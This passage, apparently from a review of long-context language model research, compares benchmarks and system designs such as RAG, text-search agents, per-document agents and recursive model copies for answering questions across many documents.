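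Most of the eight models did better with fewer documents, scoring 5% to 10% higher on MuSiQue and 10% to 20% higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On MuSiQue questions with 2,500 to 3,000 tokens of text, an additional model, Llama 3.1 70B, had an F1 of 37 out of 100 with only the supporting documents and 28 with all 20. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models were an exception and scored about the same regardless of the number of documents. Without any documents, no model scored above 8, so memory explains very little of their performance.

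Levy and colleagues conclude that handling several documents is a separate difficulty from handling a long input. However, each distractor they removed was a paragraph chosen for its similarity to the question, and they replaced it with ordinary text from a page already in the input. The models may instead have done better because they saw fewer misleading passages.

Their follow-up supports this. When they used random Wikipedia paragraphs as distractors, the large models' scores on MuSiQue rose as the number of documents increased, while scores on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell sharply. The effect of adding documents seems to depend on what the documents contain.

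*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer inputs lower performance even when a model retrieves the right evidence and the input contains no distracting text. Performance dropped by a similar amount when all the evidence came directly before the question. Having GPT-4o recite the evidence before solving the problem improved its results on RULER by up to 4%. These findings are compatible with those of Levy and colleagues, since length and the number of documents can both lower performance.

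It is unclear whether the effect of the number of documents would carry over to Loong. The inputs averaged only about 2,400 tokens for MuSiQue and 1,800 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, and every added document was a distractor. When every document is needed, removing one changes the question, so a comparable test would have to keep the evidence the same and change only how the text is divided. For example, it could present 11 subsidiaries' accounts either as separate files or as chapters of one report.

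### Evidence in weak positions

Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, varied the position of the evidence. Each input had 18 short documents, two of which contained the evidence. They divided the positions into a beginning, a middle and an end of six documents each, and put the two supporting documents either in the same third, at varying distances from each other, or in different thirds.

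One study tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,246 two-step questions from MuSiQue. On average, varying the distance between the two documents within the same third of the input changed accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points, while moving both documents to another third changed it by 8.3 points.

When the two documents were in different thirds, accuracy was below the average for the two positions and closer to that of the weaker one. Zhang and colleagues call this the weakest link effect, because an answer that needs both documents fails if the model overlooks either. The table shows the accuracy they report for two models on MuSiQue, in percent.

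| Model and positions | Both in the better third | Both in the weaker third | Average of these two | One in each third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, beginning and middle | 29.7 | 18.7 | 24.2 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, beginning and middle | 35.7 | 28.2 | 31.9 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, beginning and end | 35.7 | 27.6 | 31.6 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, middle and end | 28.2 | 27.6 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

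In every row, the last column is between the weaker score (third column) and the average, so the better-placed document still helps a little.

Under a strict weakest-link rule, where accuracy depends only on the worst-placed document, a question that needs 11 documents would be no harder than one that needs two, provided that one of the two is already in the worst position. If a model can instead overlook each document separately, accuracy falls with every document added, as in the earlier calculations of accumulating errors. Zhang and colleagues found similar position effects in questions with three and four steps, but didn't test anything near 11.

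They also tried to direct the model to overlooked evidence by telling it, "The answer is in Document X and Document Y." On MuSiQue, this raised accuracy by 4.8 to 11.5 points when both documents were at the end of the input, and it significantly helped every model in every position. They conclude that the models had mostly failed to recognize the evidence rather than to connect it.

The instruction directs the model's attention, but it also narrows the search from 18 documents to two, so Zhang and colleagues treat the gain as an upper estimate of how much recognition failures lower performance. This experiment can't be repeated on a question that needs every document, because the instruction would name all of them and add no information. Rearranging the documents wouldn't help much with such a question either, since some of the evidence would always be in a position where models use it poorly.

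Position mattered much less on NeoQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about invented news events. Many of its questions require two facts that a reader can look up in either order, such as the dates of a product launch and a later report. In MuSiQue, a reader has to learn a name from one document before knowing what to look for in another. Zhang and colleagues think this difference in order explains the result, but they acknowledge that NeoQA's answer options could also have helped. In most Loong comparison questions, a model can likewise collect the companies' figures in any order.

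### Evidence without distractors

The same study separates finding evidence from combining it more directly by giving the model only the two supporting documents. Llama 3.1 8B then answered 40.5% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, compared with an average of 23.3% when it had to find the evidence among 18 documents. The distractors therefore lowered its accuracy by about 17 points.

Llama still failed about 60% of the questions when finding the evidence was trivial. The best result with only the evidence was 44.7%, by Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on. These scores are low partly because an answer had to match the reference exactly. Zhang and colleagues estimate that more lenient scoring would add 8 to 15 points, which would still leave Llama missing at least about 45% of the questions. Difficulty recognizing the evidence explains why accuracy depends on its position, but misreading the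 evidence, failing to combine it and phrasing answers badly must account for many of the other errors.

Without any documents, the models answered at most 1.8% of the MuSiQue questions correctly. On NeoQA, four of the six model settings scored zero, and Qwen3-8B without reasoning scored 1.7%. Qwen2.5 7B scored 14.9%, probably by guessing, since it chose "unanswerable" less often than the others. With only the supporting documents, the models scored 63% to 72% on NeoQA.

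Reasoning made the distractors less harmful. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B with reasoning matched or exceeded its evidence-only score even when given all 18 documents, though it wrote about six times as many tokens on NeoQA. But pointing it to the right documents raised its accuracy on MuSiQue by 2.6 to 5.3 points, so it must have overlooked some evidence. They tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, so the leading models may overlook less.

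Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to trouble finding evidence, while Bertsch and colleagues attribute them to trouble both finding and counting it. They differ largely because they used different materials. Only two of 18 documents matter in one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, whereas nearly every text matters in the synthetic half of Oolong, so a model there has little to search for and a lot to count. Their results on reasoning also differ because a model can easily check two facts repeatedly but can't do this with thousands of texts.

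Loong's financial questions fall between these cases. A model has to find one line in each of about 11 long reports and then combine just those values. If the results from the agent logs carry over, a good model should be able to combine that many values, and would be more likely to fail by missing or misreading a line. The closest existing test of this is Zhang and colleagues' two-document condition.

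### Kinds of relation

Combining evidence can mean matching conditions, comparing cases or working out causes, but the previous experiments treat it as one skill. WildTrace sorts its questions by the relation between the clues. Chen and colleagues gave 18 models the full source for each question and had three other models grade the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 75.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 72.6% and GPT-5.5 at 71.0%.

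The models did best on intersection questions, in which scattered conditions all point to one person or event, averaging 70%. They averaged 61% on comparisons, and 53% to 54% on questions about chains, causes, the order of events and the best explanation for a set of observations. Counterfactual questions were the hardest, at 49%. They require a model to separate what happened from what would have happened otherwise, and to follow only the consequences of the alternative.

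The gap between intersection and counterfactual questions is not just a matter of weak models. For the six best models, the averages were about 85% and 64%, which is also a gap of 21 points. But its size varies greatly with the length of the source:

| Length of source in tokens | Intersection | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 128,000 | 87.5 (12 questions) | 82.4 (14) |
| 256,000 to 362,000 | 92.5 (8) | 44.3 (8) |
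| 724,000 to 1 million | 73.8 (13) | 62.2 (13) |

With so few questions in each cell, one or two unusually hard ones can move an average a lot. The type of relation also explained only about 2% of the variation in individual scores, compared with 19% for the model and 13% for length. The comparison is uncontrolled because questions about different relations also differ in their sources, clues and wording. A better test would ask several kinds of question about the same passages.

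Chen and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that models struggle to preserve the relation between clues as well as to find them. Their question about Jack Tanerton and Mamie Lee, described earlier, supports this. Qwen3.7-Plus recognized that both cases involved missing communication but merged their different causes into one general misunderstanding, and scored 36.7%.

WildTrace's overall scores are harder to interpret in this way because its answerability check had already removed questions whose clues strong models could not combine. When a strong model fails on the full novel, it more likely missed a clue or lost track of it among hundreds of thousands of other tokens. Weaker models may still fail to combine the clues.

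Evidence in separate documents is not necessarily harder to combine than evidence in one. *XL-DocBench* compared 165 questions about several related files with its other questions. Given the text of the documents, GPT-5.4 answered 43.0% of the multi-file questions correctly and 36.6% of the others. Claude Opus 4.6 did 2.5 points worse on the multi-file questions than on the others, and GPT-5.2, given page images, did 9.4 points worse.

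With only 165 questions, GPT-5.4's advantage could be chance. The label records which files a question is about, but the marked evidence can be concentrated in a few of them, so some files may not matter. The result shows that a question about several files isn't automatically harder, but it can't show how much harder a question becomes when each file is strongly needed.

The hardest questions in XL-DocBench involved keeping track of a set of items. No system tested got more than 35.8% of the ranking questions right, 30.8% of the coverage questions, or 36.4% of the questions about which items appear in one set but not another. These results agree with Oolong's and with Loong's low perfect rates on clustering.

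The best XL-DocBench result on counterfactual questions was 55.2%, well above the best results for tracking sets. This seems to clash with WildTrace, but the two benchmarks use "counterfactual" for different tasks. XL-DocBench's questions can ask for a recalculation under a changed assumption, which is mostly arithmetic once a model has the figures, while WildTrace's require the model to work out an alternative course of events.

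### Accepted length and usable length

A model can stop working well at lengths much shorter than its context window. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on seven skills, including retrieval, aggregation, reasoning and understanding code, at lengths that doubled from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. It also included a fixed set of realistic tasks at their original lengths.

For each skill, they calculated the area under the curve of score against length, which amounts to an average score over the whole range. Because the lengths double, the stretch from 512,000 to 1 million tokens counts for about half of the result. They then compared the overall score for lengths up to 128,000 tokens with the score for lengths up to 1 million.

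The longer range lowered the overall score by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5%, while GLM-4.7 without reasoning lost 60.5%. Seven models moved by two or more places in the ranking. The decline at 1 million tokens is larger than these figures show, because each score also includes the shorter lengths, and the fixed set of tasks contributes the same score to both ranges.

The comparison doesn't fully separate the input length a model accepts from the length it can use, though, because Huang and colleagues cut text from the middle of any input that exceeded a model's window. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88.2 to 47.3, but XL-DocBench lists its window as 256,000 tokens, so much of the text was probably cut at the longest lengths.

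Gemini 3.1 Pro is a cleaner case because it accepted a novel of about 950,000 tokens in WildTrace. Its retrieval score fell from 85.0 to 49.7, while its score for learning a task from examples in the input stayed at 98.3. A model's usable length can thus be a million tokens for one skill and much less for another.

The six best models in WildTrace declined less steeply, from an average of about 85% on sources of up to 128,000 tokens to 71% on those between 724,000 and 1 million. Unusually, the retrieval test in ATLAS asks for one particular item among several very similar ones, such as the third of its kind, whereas clues in a novel usually differ from the text around them. This fits Levy and colleagues' finding that the content of the distractors matters.

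Annual reports are more like the retrieval test, since different companies report the same quantities in nearly the same words. But a comparison question needs all of these similar lines, so a model is more likely to skip one or assign a figure to the wrong company than to pick the wrong line. Of the seven skills in ATLAS, only aggregation, which uses Oolong's synthetic questions, consistently requires most of the input, so the overall decline of 24.3% mainly reflects other kinds of task.

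## Systems that read only part of the input

Models use long inputs unevenly, so a system might do better by giving its model only some of the text at a time. Fetching a fixed number of passages did badly on Loong and CorpusQA, which both conclude that their questions need much more than a few passages. In November 2026, however, agents that searched the documents with text commands beat the full-input runs on Loong while taking in much less new text.

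### A fixed number of passages

Wang and colleagues tested RAG on Loong with GPT-4o and Qwen2-72B, an open model from Alibaba. They split the documents into passages of 1,024 tokens and used a search program to pick the 5, 10, 30 or 50 passages closest in meaning to the question. They tried two search programs, and the table shows GPT-4o's average scores with the one that usually did better.

| Task | Full input | 5 passages | 10 | 30 | 50 |
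|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating | 74.0 | 63.3 | 68.3 | 64.8 | 63.3 |
| Comparison | 50.5 | 34.6 | 39.5 | 47.6 | 47.1 |
| Clustering | 44.3 | 26.7 | 31.9 | 40.4 | 42.6 |
| Chain of reasoning | 58.0 | 26.2 | 30.7 | 40.8 | 42.0 |
| All | 53.5 | 34.0 | 38.7 | 45.7 | 46.5 |

RAG helped mainly on locating questions, whose evidence is in one document, and then only when the model had trouble with the full input. Retrieving ten passages raised Qwen2-72B's locating score from 54.2 to 69.2. It also raised GPT-4o's from 36.8 to 58.0 on the longest inputs, which didn't fit in its context window. For inputs of 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, many of which were too long for Qwen2-72B, retrieving 30 passages raised its average over all tasks from 35.9 to 42.6. In these cases, the full-input results that RAG was compared with came from inputs missing some of their documents.

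With 30 passages, GPT-4o's share of perfect answers on comparison questions rose from 28% to 32%, although its average score fell. Most of these questions ask for a maximum or a range, so a model can get full marks without seeing every report.

Missing evidence can't explain all of RAG's losses. Wang and colleagues give a passage size of 1,024 without a unit. If they counted tokens, fifty passages come to about 51,000 tokens, more than any input in Loong's shortest band. GPT-4o should therefore have received nearly all of the text, but it averaged 50.6 in that band with RAG, compared with 70.4 without it. Cutting up a report and sorting the pieces by relevance can separate a figure from the name of the company it belongs to. Wang and colleagues also attribute some of the loss to fragmentation.

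### Fewer passages than documents

A system that reads five passages, each from a single document, can cover at most five documents. If a question asks for the total revenue of 11 companies, the system will miss at least six of the revenues. It might still answer a question about the highest revenue correctly by luck, as in the earlier calculation for a reader who skips documents.

Fetching 11 passages doesn't solve the problem, because the search program ranks passages by similarity to the question and doesn't ensure that every document is included. A report that mentions revenue on ten pages can supply most of the passages. On Loong's financial questions, Wang and colleagues found that ten passages covered every document for only 19% to 21% of the questions, and 50 passages for 58% to 64%, even when the passages were twice as long. The share with complete evidence must be lower still, since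 a passage can come from the right report without containing the right figure. About 50 of these 700 questions are locating questions, which don't need every document.

On CorpusQA, Lu and colleagues compared RAG with an agent that reads in chunks and keeps notes. Both used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the table shows the percentage of questions each system answered correctly.

| Input length in tokens | Full input | Note-keeping agent | RAG |
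|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 128,000 | 80.2 | 67.6 | 55.9 |
| Up to 1 million | 50.7 | 45.0 | 17.4 |
| Up to 4 million | Too long | 22.1 | 2.4 |
| Up to 10 million | Too long | 11.1 | 1.2 |

Every CorpusQA document has at least 10,240 tokens, so the longest inputs, which average 7.8 million tokens, can contain up to about 770 documents. At the two greatest lengths, Lu and colleagues mark seven results for which RAG fetched fewer passages than there were documents, and they call accurate answers impossible in those cases. Their percentages nonetheless imply nine correct answers out of about 575. Accurate answers are strictly impossible only when every document is strongly needed, and some questions probably had documents that were only weakly needed. Some of the correct answers may also have been lucky guesses.

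### Keeping notes

The note-keeping agent reads the entire input, one chunk at a time. After each chunk, it updates a fixed-size set of notes and carries only those notes and the question to the next chunk. At the end, it answers from the notes alone.

This works well when the agent can summarize what it has read in a few words. To count the companies whose basic earnings per share exceed their diluted earnings, it needs only a running total. To find the universities whose graduation rate is more than 15 points above the group's average, it has to keep every name and rate until the end, because the average can't be calculated before then. With hundreds of universities, the agent may run out of space for its notes.

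The agent also scored lower than the full-input run at both lengths where they could be compared, so its advantage is that it can still run at 4 and 10 million tokens. In a small test with the open model Qwen3-30B, it averaged 789 minutes (about 13 hours) per question on the longest inputs and answered two of 12 correctly.

### One agent per document

*SPD-RAG* (for "sub-agent per document") still searches for passages, but does so separately in each document, so one document's passages can't crowd out another's. A coordinating model, which can't see the documents, turns the question into a list of facts to look for. An agent assigned to each document makes up to five searches and reports what it found, or that the document doesn't contain the fact. Another model then combines the reports.

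The test covered 102 English questions about financial reports and academic papers, all from Loong's longest length band. GPT-5 graded the answers, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues.

| Task | Questions | Full input | RAG | One agent per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating | 27 | 86.6 | 69.7 | 74.2 |
| Comparison | 15 | 42.7 | 37.7 | 42.2 |
| Clustering | 49 | 67.1 | 15.4 | 57.2 |
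| Chain of reasoning | 11 | 60.9 | 14.8 | 44.1 |
| All | 102 | 68.0 | 33.0 | 58.1 |

The clustering score rose from 15 to 57 when every document got its own agent, so ordinary RAG's main problem on these questions was that it missed documents. Searching repeatedly didn't fix this. A single agent that could make up to ten searches across all the documents scored 32.8, about the same as RAG.

The per-document design still gave perfect answers to only 18.6% of the questions, compared with 31.4% for the full input. It got two of the 49 clustering questions completely right. An answer that sorts 20 documents is wrong if one agent makes a mistake, and this system used a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for the individual documents. Using the weaker model also explains most of the savings, because the system cost 38% as much as the full-input run but processed 81% as many tokens, some of them more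 than once.

### Searching the documents as files

Belcak and colleagues gave the model more control by letting it search Loong's documents with text commands, as in their needle test. It could search for a word, list the matching lines, and read up to 8,000 characters around a match. They also limited each conversation to 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 tokens. When a conversation approached its limit, the model used a process called compaction, in which it wrote a short recap and continued in a new conversation that contained only the question and the recap.

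The table shows the average score and perfect rate for all 1,600 questions, with input tokens in millions.

| Setup | Claude Opus 4.5 | New / cached input | GPT 5.6 Sol | New / cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | 70.1, 38.9% | 272.0 / 0 | 79.3, 44.4% | 272.0 / 0 |
| 48,000-token limit | 79.8, 52.6% | 57.6 / 232.1 | 84.6, 53.0% | 23.7 / 85.1 |
| 32,000-token limit | 80.2, 53.7% | 54.6 / 174.5 | 84.0, 52.1% | 23.5 / 69.7 |
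| 16,000-token limit | 79.3, 53.4% | 55.4 / 115.2 | 82.7, 51.9% | 31.1 / 61.0 |

Both models scored higher at every limit than they did with the full input. With the 48,000-token limit, Claude's new input was about 36,000 tokens per question (21% of its full-input run), or roughly 3,300 per document. GPT's was about 15,000 tokens per question (9%), or roughly 1,300 per document.

Those figures leave out cached input, the earlier part of the conversation that the model receives again with each command. With cached tokens included, Claude received 290 million tokens at the 48,000-token limit, slightly more than in the full-input run. The claim that the agents read a small part of the input therefore applies only to distinct text. Because cached tokens are cheaper, the cost still fell from about $1,370 to $534 for Claude and from $1,090 to $253 for GPT.

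Locating questions alone can't account for the results. Even if Claude's best run got full marks on all 250 locating questions, it must also have got full marks on at least 609 of the other 1,350 questions, or 45%. The same calculation gives 28% for the full-input run. At the two higher limits, the median number of compactions was zero, so most questions fit in one short conversation.

### A citation question answered by text search

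One published trace shows how this works. The question is about the citation links between three papers, which together contain about 138,000 characters. The paper to analyze introduces a model called OpenMoE. The agent searches the other two files for that name:

`grep -rn -i -E "OpenMoE" doc02.txt doc03.txt`

The command prints every line that contains the name, along with its file and line number. One result is line 279 of the second file, a bibliography entry, so the second paper cites OpenMoE. The agent then reads the first 1,000 of that file's 45,000 characters to find the paper's title. The paper is *Lory*, which is about training a similar type of model.

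The excerpt leaves out some intermediate steps. To answer the whole question, the agent would also have to check whether OpenMoE cites either of the other papers, for example by searching its bibliography for their titles.

The model saw a few lines of text, but the search command scanned both files from beginning to end. If the command finds no match in a file, the search pattern appears nowhere in it, whereas a document missing from RAG results may have ranked too low. An exhaustive text search can therefore check weakly needed documents, such as a paper that turns out not to cite OpenMoE, without a model reading them.

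The method requires the agent to know what to search for. Paper titles are easy to find because bibliographies repeat them nearly word for word. A company's cash balance is harder to find because one report may call it "cash and cash equivalents" and another just "cash", so the agent needs to try both. No list of search words would reliably identify the most pessimistic of five reports.

### How much of the gain comes from reading less

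The full-input runs were weak baselines, partly because Claude and GPT wrote only about 190 and 60 tokens per question, while the agents wrote about 3,400 and 3,900 in their best runs. The two setups therefore differ both in how much the model reads and in how much it reasons. A full-input run with the same amount of reasoning would separate these effects, but Belcak and colleagues don't report one.

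The comparison is cleaner for GPT 5.6 Sol because its context window fits every Loong input. It gained at most 5.3 points. On AA-LCR's 100 questions, GPT went from 82 correct answers to 83, while Claude went from 65 to 84. On LongBench v2, GPT gained 1.8 points and Claude lost 0.4. These results are good evidence that a strong model loses little or nothing on such questions by reading selectively. They are much weaker evidence that reading less makes it more accurate.

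The strength of the model also seems to matter a lot. *Realize What Matters* tested CodeAgent, in which the model writes and runs its own code to explore the documents, with the small open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. It answered 29.0% of Loong questions and 23.7% of CorpusQA questions correctly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, searched a folder of the CorpusQA documents and answered 67% of the questions correctly with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 70% with Claude Sonnet 5. The two agents also use different software, so the model may not explain the whole gap.

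The paper's own system instead has the small Qwen model read every document three times. The model first summarizes what each document contributes to the question, then does so again with the other documents' summaries in view. Next, it fills in a table or similar structure from the original documents, and an agent works out the answer. This system scored 70.6% on CorpusQA for $439, doing as well as Claude Code with Sonnet 5, which searched the documents and cost $1,625.

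### Splitting the work among copies of a model

Text search can't skip much of the input when nearly every token matters, as in the synthetic half of Oolong. A system can still avoid long contexts by dividing the text among several model calls.

Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab proposed recursive language models in 2025. The model works in a programming session, where it writes code to examine pieces of the input, sees only short results, and can call copies of itself on the pieces. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested the method on Oolong's synthetic questions, among others. Sandlund (2026) reports in *Trained Agentic Context Management* that it did better than the underlying models alone on retrieval and aggregation tasks. But the method depends on the model choosing a good way to divide the work. With the small Qwen model used in *Realize What Matters*, it answered 29.0% of Loong questions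 and 27.4% of CorpusQA questions correctly, hardly better than CodeAgent.

Sandlund gave models two tools, one for reading a stretch of the document and one for starting a copy of themselves with new instructions. Without training, they used the tools badly. GPT-5.4 sometimes handed the original question unchanged to a copy, and Claude Opus 4.6 started so many copies that Sandlund abandoned a 100-question test after it had cost more than $300. Sandlund therefore trained a small Qwen model on examples of how to divide such work.

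To count the positive reviews in a long list, for example, the trained model can split the text in half and pass each half to a copy of itself. The copies keep splitting the text until each piece is short enough to read. The copies at the bottom label the reviews and count the positive ones, and those above them add up the counts. If a review spans two pieces, the copy whose piece contains its beginning counts it. For questions that depend on order, the copies work one after another and pass on a running result, much like the note-keeping agent.

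No copy could hold more than 8,000 tokens. The table compares results on Oolong's synthetic questions, where a perfect score is 1 and guessing scores about 0.2.

| Input length in tokens | GPT-5.4, full input | Small trained model, 8,000 per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 40,000 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 80,000 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 160,000 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 320,000 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Sandlund concludes that the small model is as strong as GPT-5.4 on documents over 40,000 tokens. This is roughly right, but each score is based on 30 questions, GPT-5.4 was clearly ahead at 160,000 tokens, and neither system did well. The copies' errors in labeling and adding also build up as the text grows. On RULER's task of finding the most common words, the trained model's score fell from perfect at 10,000 tokens to 0.18 at 320,000.

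Together, the copies read the whole text. A short context therefore doesn't imply that a system has read only part of the input.

### What the results prove

Wang and colleagues argue that RAG's failure on Loong shows that the benchmark measures how well a model handles long contexts, but Belcak and colleagues argue that long contexts aren't necessary. Bertsch and colleagues argue that aggregation over a long input remains a useful test even though a system could split up some of the inputs. These arguments are easier to compare if one asks separately whether a system checks every document and whether a model reads every token.

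| Design | Checks every document? | A model reads every token? |
|---|---|---|
| RAG with a fixed number of passages | No | No |
| Agent with text search | If it searches every file for the right words | No |
| One agent per document | Yes | No |
| Note-keeping agent, or copies that divide the text | Yes | Yes |

RAG does poorly on Loong partly because it misses documents, which supports the claim that many of the questions need most of their documents. RAG's poor performance doesn't show that the questions need most of the tokens. Designs that check every document without reading all of it recovered much, and sometimes all, of the loss. Wang and colleagues also assume that the alternative to RAG is reading everything in one go, which was reasonable in 2024 but isn't now.

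Belcak and colleagues distinguish between information that must be in the model's context and information that it can fetch when needed. An agent that has tossed a coin a thousand times will forget some results if it has to keep compacting its history, but it can look up the 500th toss if a program records them. Their results on Loong support this distinction. They also infer that such tasks need little information, which fits Loong's financial questions.

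The agents' commands could still scan every file, so this doesn't mean that the documents are dispensable. Belcak and colleagues' seven benchmarks also didn't include Oolong or CorpusQA, the clearest cases in which nearly every token matters. They acknowledge that some tasks may still benefit from long contexts. Sandlund's experiment suggests that even those tasks may not require long contexts, but the total amount of reading would not fall.

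Bertsch and colleagues accept that a program could have a model label each of Oolong's synthetic texts separately and then count the labels. They defend the test partly on the grounds that people who upload large files and ask a question about them rarely divide the task into steps first. A score on the full input therefore shows what such a user would get from a model alone. For a system that divides the text, the same questions measure how well it plans the division, labels the texts and adds up the results.

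Their stronger argument is about the game transcripts, where players may discuss one spell over many turns or return to it much later. If a system cuts the transcript mid-discussion, two agents may each count the spell, or neither may recognize it. The argument is plausible but largely untested, because Belcak and colleagues didn't use the transcripts and Sandlund ran only the synthetic questions.

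*Realize What Matters* divides *Dracula* into 46 separate documents, including letters and diaries, and asks whom Dracula killed on his way to England and during his stay there. The captain of his ship writes in the log that he will tie his hands to the wheel, and a newspaper later reports an unnamed corpse lashed to the helm. An agent must read both to learn that the captain died. The paper's own system found all 13 victims because it reread each document after summarizing the others. All nine other systems tested, including recursive language models, missed deaths on the ship. This single question was chosen to illustrate the strengths of the paper's system, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

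Most of Loong's financial questions don't require a model to see the reports together, since it can collect the figures in any order. In *SPD-RAG*, reading each report separately barely reduced performance on the 15 comparison questions. A deletion check would show that every report is needed to list the balances in order, but not whether a model has to see any two of them together.
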